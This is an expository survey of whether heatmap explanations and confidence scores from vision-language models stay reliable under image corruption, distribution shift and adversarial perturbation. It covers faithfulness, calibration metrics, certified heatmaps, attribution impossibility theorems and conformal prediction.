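# Reliability of explanations and confidence in vision-language models under distribution shift and adversarial input

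## Explanations, confidence scores and the inputs that test them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, others write text about the picture, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) also output an action, such as the path a car should drive. Many of these systems provide a heatmap of the image regions that supposedly influenced the answer, a written reason, or a confidence score to help people decide when to trust them. Research on whether these signals are reliable began with image classifiers in the late 2010s and has since moved to VLMs. Much of it concerns images that are degraded, come from an unfamiliar source, or have been deliberately altered, which is when people would need the signals most.

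Suppose a hospital gives a VLM a chest X-ray and asks for a diagnosis. The model answers "pneumonia" with 90% confidence and shows a heatmap with a red patch over the lower right lung. Even if the patient does have pneumonia, the heatmap and the confidence score can both be wrong.

A doctor will take the red patch to mean that this part of the film pushed the model towards its answer. That is a causal claim about the model, and a correct diagnosis doesn't confirm it, because the model may have used something outside the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image classifier to name the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the films from two of them. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films at one and 1.2% at the other, so a rule that ranked patients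 by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers swapped the small left/right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, and the predicted odds of the disease moved with the markers. A model may even answer correctly without the film. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked a language model questions about X-rays without giving it the images, and it scored 91.8% on a subset where the finding was always present.

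A single answer is either right or wrong, so a 90% confidence score can only be accurate for a group of answers. About nine in ten of the answers the model gives at 90% should be right. If the model gives every answer that score, including the wrong ones, the score may be accurate for the group, but the doctor can't use it to tell whether the answer for this patient is one of the wrong ones.

### Three types of model and their explanations

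CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a model that matches images with text. It converts the image and the text into one vector each and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them. According to *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training* (2022), training on 400 million image-text pairs makes that score high for matching images and captions. To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per candidate label ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat") and takes the label whose sentence scores highest. Because CLIP does not generate text, its explanations are heatmaps.

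A text-generating VLM joins an image encoder to a pretrained language model. It produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Researchers who ask a yes-or-no question often skip the reply and compare the scores of the "Yes" and "No" tokens. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for pneumonia and warns that the result is not automatically a calibrated probability. One reason for caution is that "Yes" and "No" together may receive only a small part of the total probability, with the rest spread over other tokens.

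VLAs also output actions. A driving VLA typically describes the scene, reasons about it in text and then outputs a trajectory. The intermediate stage need not be prose; *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, covers any identifiable structure that organises information about the road before the final decision. Explaining a trajectory therefore involves two links, whereas explaining an answer about a photograph involves one. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes whether the trajectory follows the written reasoning from whether the reasoning reflects what caused the trajectory. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but its text mentions a red light, the text gives the wrong cause, even if braking was sensible.

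Most heatmap methods were developed for image classifiers before VLMs existed. The exception is patch-text similarity, which particularly suits CLIP. The image encoder divides the picture into patches, then software compares each patch's vector with the text vector and enlarges the grid of scores to cover the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this CLIP's most direct explanation in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, because it needs no calculation beyond the one that produces the score. They also found that the raw map tends to highlight the background instead of the object.

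Attention maps use the weights with which a transformer, the type of network behind most VLMs, mixes information between tokens. A simple version shows how heavily the output drew on each image patch in one layer. Attention rollout combines the layers by repeated multiplication,

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1},$$

where $A_L$ holds the attention weights of layer $L$ and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the information that passes the layer unmixed. Such maps are cheap, but *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes their hotspots as noisy and non-causal: a patch can receive a great deal of attention and contribute little.

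Gradient methods ask how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For a score $F(x)$ on image $x$ the basic map is

$$M(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

and the score can be a class, a token or, as in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), the similarity between a picture and a long description. Raw gradients are noisy, and several variants try to settle them. SmoothGrad averages the map over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, which gives a coarse blob in place of a speckle.

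Occlusion methods don't need access to the model's internals. They slide a blank square over the image and record how far the score drops at each position. RISE, a related method, covers the image with many random masks and combines them according to the scores they produce. This approach comes closest to a causal experiment, but it takes many runs, and an image with a blank square in it is itself unusual. None of these explanation methods behaves the same on every network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on eight architectures and found that rankings established on older convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

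*Believing without Seeing* (2025) distinguishes two forms of written reasoning by their order. In chain of thought, a model writes its reasons before answering, so the answer formally depends on the text. In the other form, the model answers first and then justifies its answer. Only reasons written before the answer can influence it, and whether they did has to be tested.

### Where a confidence score comes from

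The 90% on the doctor's screen could have come from any of several places, and they need not agree.

The cheapest source is token probability. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the average probability that the model gave to each token of its own answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens and $x$ is the image with its question. This costs nothing extra, but it measures confidence in a wording. A model quite sure of the diagnosis may split its probability between "pneumonia" and "consolidation consistent with pneumonia".

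Stated confidence is the number a model writes when a user asks how confident it is. Users can ask for it in any chat interface, but the number is generated text, and a model can learn to write "90%" as it would any other stock phrase.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that uses a model's hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, to predict whether an answer is correct. Researchers train it on hidden states from many answers whose correctness they know. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports, for text-only reasoning models, that such a probe was well calibrated on factual questions where the same model's stated confidence was too high. Because the training examples come from a particular set of images or questions, a probe may be less reliable on others.

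The remaining source is agreement among repeated answers. Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often the answers match. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should repeat its answer, but notes that a model can also repeat a mistake. A refinement called semantic entropy, which *VL-Calibration* (2026) lists among the sampling methods, groups answers by meaning before comparing them, so two phrasings of the same diagnosis count as agreement.

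The choice between these measures often depends on access to the model. Stated confidence and agreement require only the text of the replies, but reading token probabilities or hidden states requires a developer's access or an open model. Below, "internal confidence" means a score read from token probabilities or hidden states.

Such scores matter in practice because confidence gates use them to accept answers above a threshold and pass the rest to a person or a fallback system. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that a gate needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. If every score were ten points too high, a hospital could correct for this by raising the threshold ten points, but changing the threshold would not fix scores that were in the wrong order.

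### Degraded, unfamiliar and altered images

Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. Researchers study two main forms of it, and study deliberate attacks separately.

A corruption is an unintended degradation of an image, typically blur, fog, glare or low light. Experimenters normally produce corruptions with software, in graded steps, so that they can plot a signal against severity. Ferdous's low-light condition multiplies brightness by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15, depending on severity, and adds noise. The compression condition saves the image at JPEG quality 30, 15 or 7. The scene doesn't change, so the correct answer stays the same until the image is too degraded for anyone to make out.

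Wider shift changes what the images show or how they were taken, as when they come from another hospital, another make of scanner or a country with different road signs. The individual images may have no defects. When Zech and colleagues trained a classifier on X-rays from two hospital systems, it scored 0.931 at ranking new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 at ranking X-rays from a third. Wider shift is harder than blur to study in graded steps because many things change at once.

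An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen for its effect on a model's output. The attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would move the output as desired, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. A pixel budget keeps the result close to the original. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, so changes too faint for a person to notice can add up to a large effect on the network.

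This kind of budget, written $L_\infty$, caps the change to any single value. Other studies use an $L_2$ budget, which caps the length of the whole change, treated as one long vector. The figures are not interchangeable, because moving every value in that same image by the full 8/255 produces an $L_2$ length of about 12.2.

An attacker can change the heatmap without changing the answer, partly because a gradient map depends on the slope of the model's function, while the answer depends only on which output is highest. The attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues changes the confidence and leaves every character of the answer the same. Such attacks are awkward for users because neither the answer nor the image appears to have changed.

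### Faithful, plausible, stable, grounded

People easily confuse the four terms this literature uses for the quality of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two of them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model decided.

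Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that researchers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. Researchers can instead intervene, for example by erasing a region that a heatmap marks as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to written reasoning, where fluent prose makes it especially easy for an explanation to seem plausible.

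Stability concerns what happens to an explanation when the input changes a little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations, and proposed a measure:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

Here $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, and the maximum is taken over a small neighbourhood of $x$. A large value means that some slight change to the image changes the heatmap a lot.

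Stability alone is a weak reason to trust an explanation. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that a system giving the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation. Real methods can come close to this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, working down from the top layer, and redrew the heatmaps as they went. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. Basic gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector. An edge map of an X-ray will survive a little noise and trace the ribs and heart even if the network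 has learned nothing.

The converse case, in which a heatmap ought to move, gets less attention. *ExSum* (2022) gives a minimal example, a decision tree whose first split tests whether a certain feature exceeds 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, at 2.99 and 3.01, go down separate branches and may then use entirely different features, in which case the correct explanations differ even though the inputs are nearly identical. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows something similar in a small neural network, where slight perturbations left the predicted class unchanged but moved the internal representations of some points close to those of the other class. In the X-ray case, glare over the lungs might lead the model to stop using the cloudy patch and rely on the hospital's marker in the corner instead. The answer would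 still be "pneumonia", but a faithful heatmap would move from the lung to the corner.

If a heatmap shifts while the answer stays the same, either the explanation method is fragile or the model has changed its grounds for the answer, and the stability measure above cannot distinguish the two. Many such tests assume that similar inputs with similar outputs imply similar reasoning, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing. Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation instead of the change in the image. This helps if distance between hidden vectors is a reasonable proxy for difference in reasoning. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the right standard depends on the purpose, since someone debugging a model wants the unstable influences included, while someone studying the disease may want them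 left out. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the answer seems closer to the debugger, because the doctor needs to see when the heatmap moves to the corner marker.

An answer or explanation is grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether answers are grounded by changing the X-ray. A grounded answer should flip when the X-ray is replaced with one from another patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite, and it should stay the same when the original X-ray is mildly altered. Both checks are necessary because a model that changed its answer at random whenever the image changed would do well on the swap. Lotfinia and colleagues guard against this by adding a swap to another patient with the same finding. They take the share of correct answers that change under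 the opposite-finding swap and subtract the share that change under the same-finding swap. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the answer it explains is completely ungrounded. A heatmap that puts all its weight on the corner marker of an X-ray may accurately show what the model relied on. If so, it is more useful than a heatmap that plausibly highlights the lung when the model didn't use it, because it reveals the bad decision.

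### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores need their own vocabulary, because "the confidence is good" can mean two things that have little to do with each other. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy on average. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

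$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is easier to understand as a probability. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

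$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the score points the wrong way. (Medical papers also use this measure, often as "AUC", for how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The figures from Zech and colleagues are of that sort. A model can rank patients well and its own mistakes badly.)

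Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.90 for every answer and gets 90 of 100 clear images right. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. There are 90 × 10 = 900 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and all 900 are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The confidence score is perfectly calibrated on these images, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A gate set at 0.80 would accept every answer and one set at 0.95 would reject every answer, and no setting would reject only the ten errors.

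When the light fails, the model gets only 22 of 100 answers right, but its confidence in each is still 0.90. ECE rises to |0.22 − 0.90| = 0.68. AUROC stays at 0.5, because all 22 × 78 = 1,716 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are again ties. ECE rose because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. The confidence scores carried no information about individual answers before the light failed either, but high accuracy had hidden this.

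The example closely resembles a real result. Ferdous had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, identify dishes in photographs. Accuracy fell from 99% on clear pictures to 22% in the darkest condition, where the average stated confidence was still 0.87 and the ECE was 0.650.

The measures can also disagree in the other direction. If the model gave 0.99 to its 22 right answers and 0.98 to its 78 wrong ones, ECE would be about 0.76, which is very poor, but AUROC would be 1, and a gate set at 0.985 would separate the answers perfectly. Discrimination therefore matters first for a gate, while a person who reads "90%" and acts on the number needs calibration as well. AUROC is unreliable when errors are rare. If 99 of 100 answers are right, it depends entirely on where the one wrong answer ranks.

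### What different studies can settle

A mathematical proof can cover every image within a perturbation budget, which no number of trials can do. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, for example, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify that no perturbation below a given size will move particular pixels of a smoothed heatmap into or out of the most important group. The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified map can still be unfaithful to the model. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists within the budget, but gives little evidence of how often such inputs would occur by accident. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak or had too little access to the model.

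Experiments on degraded and unfamiliar images measure how far accuracy, heatmaps and confidence move, on average, at a given level of blur or at a new hospital. To learn whether an answer depended on the evidence at all, researchers have to remove or edit that evidence, by swapping an X-ray, deleting a pedestrian from a street scene or rewriting the model's reasoning before it acts. Studies of users and deployed systems test whether doctors and drivers make better decisions when they see explanations and confidence scores. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter shows that even a false explanation may well improve people's decisions.

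## Mathematical results on what can be guaranteed

### Why a heatmap can change while the score does not

A gradient heatmap is a first derivative of the score. How fast the heatmap itself changes depends on the second derivative, or curvature, and a function can curve sharply while its values hardly move. Take a model with two inputs,

$$g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(100\,x_2),$$

whose gradient is $(1,\ \cos(100\,x_2))$. At $x_2 = 0$ the sine is 0 and the slope in $x_2$ is +1, so the heatmap rates the two inputs as equally important. Now move $x_2$ to $\pi/100$, about 0.031. The sine is 0 again and the score is exactly what it was, but the slope in $x_2$ is −1. An input that counted in favour of the answer now appears to count just as strongly against it. Heatmaps that drop the sign have the same problem, because halfway along, at $\pi/200$, the slope is 0 and $x_2$ disappears from the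 map, although the score has moved by only 0.01.

The ripple in this function is small but oscillates quickly, so each differentiation multiplies its height by 100. It adds at most 0.01 to the score, but up to 1 to the slope and up to 100 to the curvature.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that trained image classifiers behave in much the same way. They picked a target heatmap, usually one from a different picture, and adjusted an image's pixels in small steps to make its heatmap more like the target, while penalising any change in the network's output. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Every image kept its classification, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001, but a picture of a dog could end up with the heatmap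 of a cat. Researchers have since attacked the heatmaps of VLMs too.

Their explanation is geometric. All the images that receive the same score form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface, so the heatmap turns only as fast as the surface bends. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0),$$

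where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On a crumpled surface that path can be much longer than the straight line, so two nearly identical images may have very different heatmaps. In the example above, the sharpest curvature is 100 and the path is about 0.038 long, which gives a bound of 3.8. The actual change is 1.41. A bound of 3.8 is no guarantee at all, since two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, and the only way to a useful one is to reduce the curvature.

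Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Its kink at 0 puts creases in the surface, where the curvature is infinite. To reduce this curvature, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which is smoother for smaller $\beta$. They do this only when drawing the heatmap, so the network's answers don't change. A $\beta$ of around 1 largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate even when attacked directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. The bound covers only gradient maps, and the evidence for the other methods is experimental.

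Smoothing also changes what the heatmap describes. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to $x_2$ in the example, the slope in $x_2$ shrinks to about a hundredth of its former size and the map stays close to (1, 0) whatever the value of $x_2$. That map is a fair summary of a function in which $x_2$ hardly matters, but the raw gradient gives a much better prediction of what happens when $x_2$ changes by 0.01 from 0. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps drawn using softplus with a small $\beta$ resemble maps from guided backpropagation, whose output barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Some of the extra stability from softplus may therefore come from the map depending less on what the network has learned.

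Training also leaves much of the gradient undetermined. Natural photographs occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that one can fix a function's values on such a sheet and still choose its slopes freely in the directions that leave it. Suppose $x_2$ were 0 in every real photograph. Then $x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$ and $x_1 - 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$ would give the same outputs on all of them but opposite heatmap values for $x_2$. A developer could use this freedom to hide a model's reliance on some feature without changing any images.

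### Why robust training gives clearer heatmaps

Adversarial training was meant to protect a network's answers by training it on deliberately perturbed images with the correct labels. Researchers noticed that it also made gradient heatmaps sharper and more concentrated on the object. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) traces this to the boundaries between classes. A linear classifier has one boundary, and the direction perpendicular to it explains every decision. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of pixel space, so the gradient in one region may be perpendicular to a boundary other than the nearest one, or to the extension of a boundary beyond the point where it ends.

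They prove that if a heatmap changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, the gradient at an image differs from the perpendicular at the nearest boundary by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that boundary. Robust training makes $\lambda$ smaller but also pushes the boundary further away, so the bound alone doesn't show whether the match improves. It did improve in their measurements on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where the average gap was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained against perturbations of $L_2$ length 3. It is less certain how much of the visual clarity this explains. A closer match correlated with better placement of the heatmap on the labelled object by two measures (0.40 and 0.46), but not by two others (−0.19 and 0.07).

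In one experiment, training a network for robustness stabilized its heatmaps much more than smoothing them did. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, attacked the gradient heatmaps of several networks and measured the overlap between the most important pixels before and after the attack. The overlap was 0.34 for an ordinary network, 0.65 for one trained with TRADES, a method intended to protect predictions, and 0.84 for one trained specifically to keep its heatmaps steady. Smoothing the ordinary network's heatmaps raised the overlap only to 0.39. A hospital that buys a finished model can smooth its heatmaps but usually can't retrain the model.

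### Certified heatmaps

Randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for classifiers, gives a guarantee against all perturbations up to a certain size. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and records the most common outcome. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and if an attacker shifts the image slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Any outcome that holds in most of the first cloud must therefore hold in most of the second, whatever network is involved. If the outcome has probability $p$ before the shift and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then after a shift of length $r$ its probability is at least

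$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Anani and colleagues apply this to each pixel of a heatmap. A heatmap consists of continuous values, so they first rank the pixels and keep only a yes-or-no label, "important" for the top $K$% and "unimportant" for the rest. They then add noise to the image 100 times, redraw the heatmap each time and count how often each pixel gets each label. If they can establish with 99.9% confidence that a pixel gets the same label with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, they certify it. Otherwise they abstain and colour the pixel grey. Setting the formula above to one half, the point where the majority could flip, gives the radius of the guarantee:

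$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With the default values, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. Raising $\tau$ to 0.9 would increase $R$ to 0.19 but leave more pixels grey. With $\tau = 0.95$, 100 samples would be too few to certify any pixel, because even if all 100 heatmaps agree about a pixel, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on the true probability is only about 0.93.

They tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, none of them a VLM. Four were convolutional networks and one was a vision transformer, to which two of the methods did not carry over. For maps drawn pixel by pixel, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the network layer by layer) had the most certified pixels, and integrated gradients had almost none. Maps drawn from the last layer and enlarged were generally steadier because they are coarser. Methods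 that weight a late layer's feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, certified far fewer pixels on the transformer than on the convolutional networks, while RISE did well on both. This difference matters for VLMs because they mostly use transformers.

A radius of 0.10 is tiny: in a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker who can shift each value by up to 8/255 can make a change of length 12.2, about 120 times as long. Within the certified radius, the attacker could alter only about 650 of the image's 150,528 values by one brightness level each. More samples would not close the gap. Certifying a radius of 12.2 at the same threshold would require a $\sigma$ of about 18, enough noise to hide the image completely.

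The certificate is a worst-case guarantee, however, and the test behind it uses much larger changes. Random noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ has a typical length of 58 in such an image. A certified pixel has kept its label in most of those noisy copies, which is decent evidence that ordinary sensor noise of that strength will usually not change the label. It gives little assurance against blur, glare or a change of scanner, which do not look like Gaussian noise.

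Certifying individual pixels also makes the result easy to misread. A block of certified pixels over the lung looks like a confirmed finding, but the certificate establishes only that the block will stay there under attack. Wang and Kong's certificate instead gives one number for the whole map, the minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed heatmap before and after an attack. That number doesn't show which parts of the map are stable, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for evidence about the disease.

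Some of the explanations Anani and colleagues tested were stable but not faithful. Plain gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps, taken from the last layer of the convolutional networks, were among the most certifiable. But when the researchers placed four pictures in a grid and asked for the evidence for one of them, these maps pointed to the right picture no more often than chance. The maps showed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. Similarly, a driving model's written reasons can be perfectly consistent with its actions without having caused them.

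Another of their tests shows how hard faithfulness is to measure. Deleting the pixels certified as important sharply lowered the classifier's confidence even when those pixels formed an uninformative grid pattern. The researchers suspect that deleting pixels in a regular grid damages the image in a way that lowers the network's confidence, whether or not those pixels mattered.

### What a heatmap cannot reveal about a model

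Even if a heatmap is perfectly steady, a user would still want to know whether it can be used to answer questions about the model, such as whether the diagnosis would change if a watermark on the X-ray were brighter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a widely used group of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can't be relied on for this. A method is complete if its values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for this image and the score for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel's value depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP divides the score among the inputs by averaging over many combinations of them.

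These properties don't guarantee that an attribution shows how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, although people often choose the methods because of them. In a model with one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus $f$ at the baseline, whereas the user is asking about the slope at $x$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 0.8. One model's output rises from 0 to 0.5 and is flat for inputs above 0.6. A second model's output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.7, then rises steeply and passes 0.5 at 0.8. Both attributions are 0.5, but a small change to the input has no effect on the first model's output and a large effect on the second's. A third model's output could dip below 0 and rise steeply back through 0 at 0.8. Its attribution would be 0, although the model is highly sensitive to the input.

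The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A user looks at the attribution of a pixel and applies some rule to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to that pixel near the image, for instance "it ignores the pixel" and "it reacts to it". Call the rule's success rates under the two descriptions specificity and sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model that fits. Then for any complete and linear method and any rule,

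$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both.

The result needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image nearly always does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave the same way near the image but vary freely elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Linear models don't meet the second assumption, and these methods give the right answer for them.

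The theorem concerns the least favourable model, while a hospital has one particular model trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied simpler and more typical models. For the simple family $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they prove that the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ordinary networks on three small image collections and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a single pixel. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, as were the local methods plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. The local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. Single pixels rarely matter much to a classifier, though, and a doctor who looks at a red patch is asking about a region. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't test them.

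Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of 0. For example, air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, and a model could rely on that darkness even though the heatmap would show almost nothing there.

The theorem doesn't cover attention maps, Grad-CAM or patch-text similarity, which are not complete in this sense, but that is not evidence that they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, which is what a derivative measures. For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered images and check how the output changes. If there is a known limit to how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a real dependence shrinks with every run, but the number of runs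 needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. In one of their examples, with ten watermark pixels, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

That figure applies to someone who has no idea which change matters. Checking a specific suspicion takes far fewer runs of the model. The researchers who swapped the left/right markers between X-rays needed only two runs per film to see whether the predicted odds of COVID-19 followed the marker.

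*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when a developer retrains a model and two features carry nearly the same information. There are then equally accurate models that rank the two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, and the only way to keep it stable is to average over many models and report a tie. The paper's measurements come from tabular data and mostly from decision-tree models, but the same problem could arise with X-rays. If a hospital's marker and the disease nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the marker and the next a network that relies on the lung. A heatmap that moves after a software update may therefore be correct for both versions of the model.

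### Guarantees about the answer

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about a model's answers without explaining the model. It returns a set of labels, such as pneumonia and pulmonary oedema, instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set will contain the correct one at least as often as the user specifies, for example 90% of the time.

Split conformal prediction needs labelled images that the model has not trained on. Each image gets a score for how poorly the model did on the correct label, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that label. With 99 such images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the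 ranking, and the set includes that label in 90 of them.

This argument holds for any model, but a bad model has to return larger sets to meet the guarantee, so the size of the set indicates how uncertain the model is. The condition on the images, called exchangeability, is that every order in which the 100 could have arrived must be equally likely. The guarantee is also an average over images, so it does not ensure that 90% of the sets for patients like this one will be correct. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, note that a full guarantee of that kind is impossible, and tried to approximate it by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new image. Using the cosine similarity of the image vectors directly brought no improvement, but a non-linear transformation of it made the sets smaller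 and preserved the average guarantee.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed the effect on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using intervals instead of sets of labels. At a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% on data like the calibration data and 82.2% after they resampled the test data to favour certain conditions. Weighting each calibration example by how much more common such inputs are in the new data than in the old brought coverage back to 90.8%. They knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. In practice, users would have to estimate the weights from a large supply of unlabelled new data.

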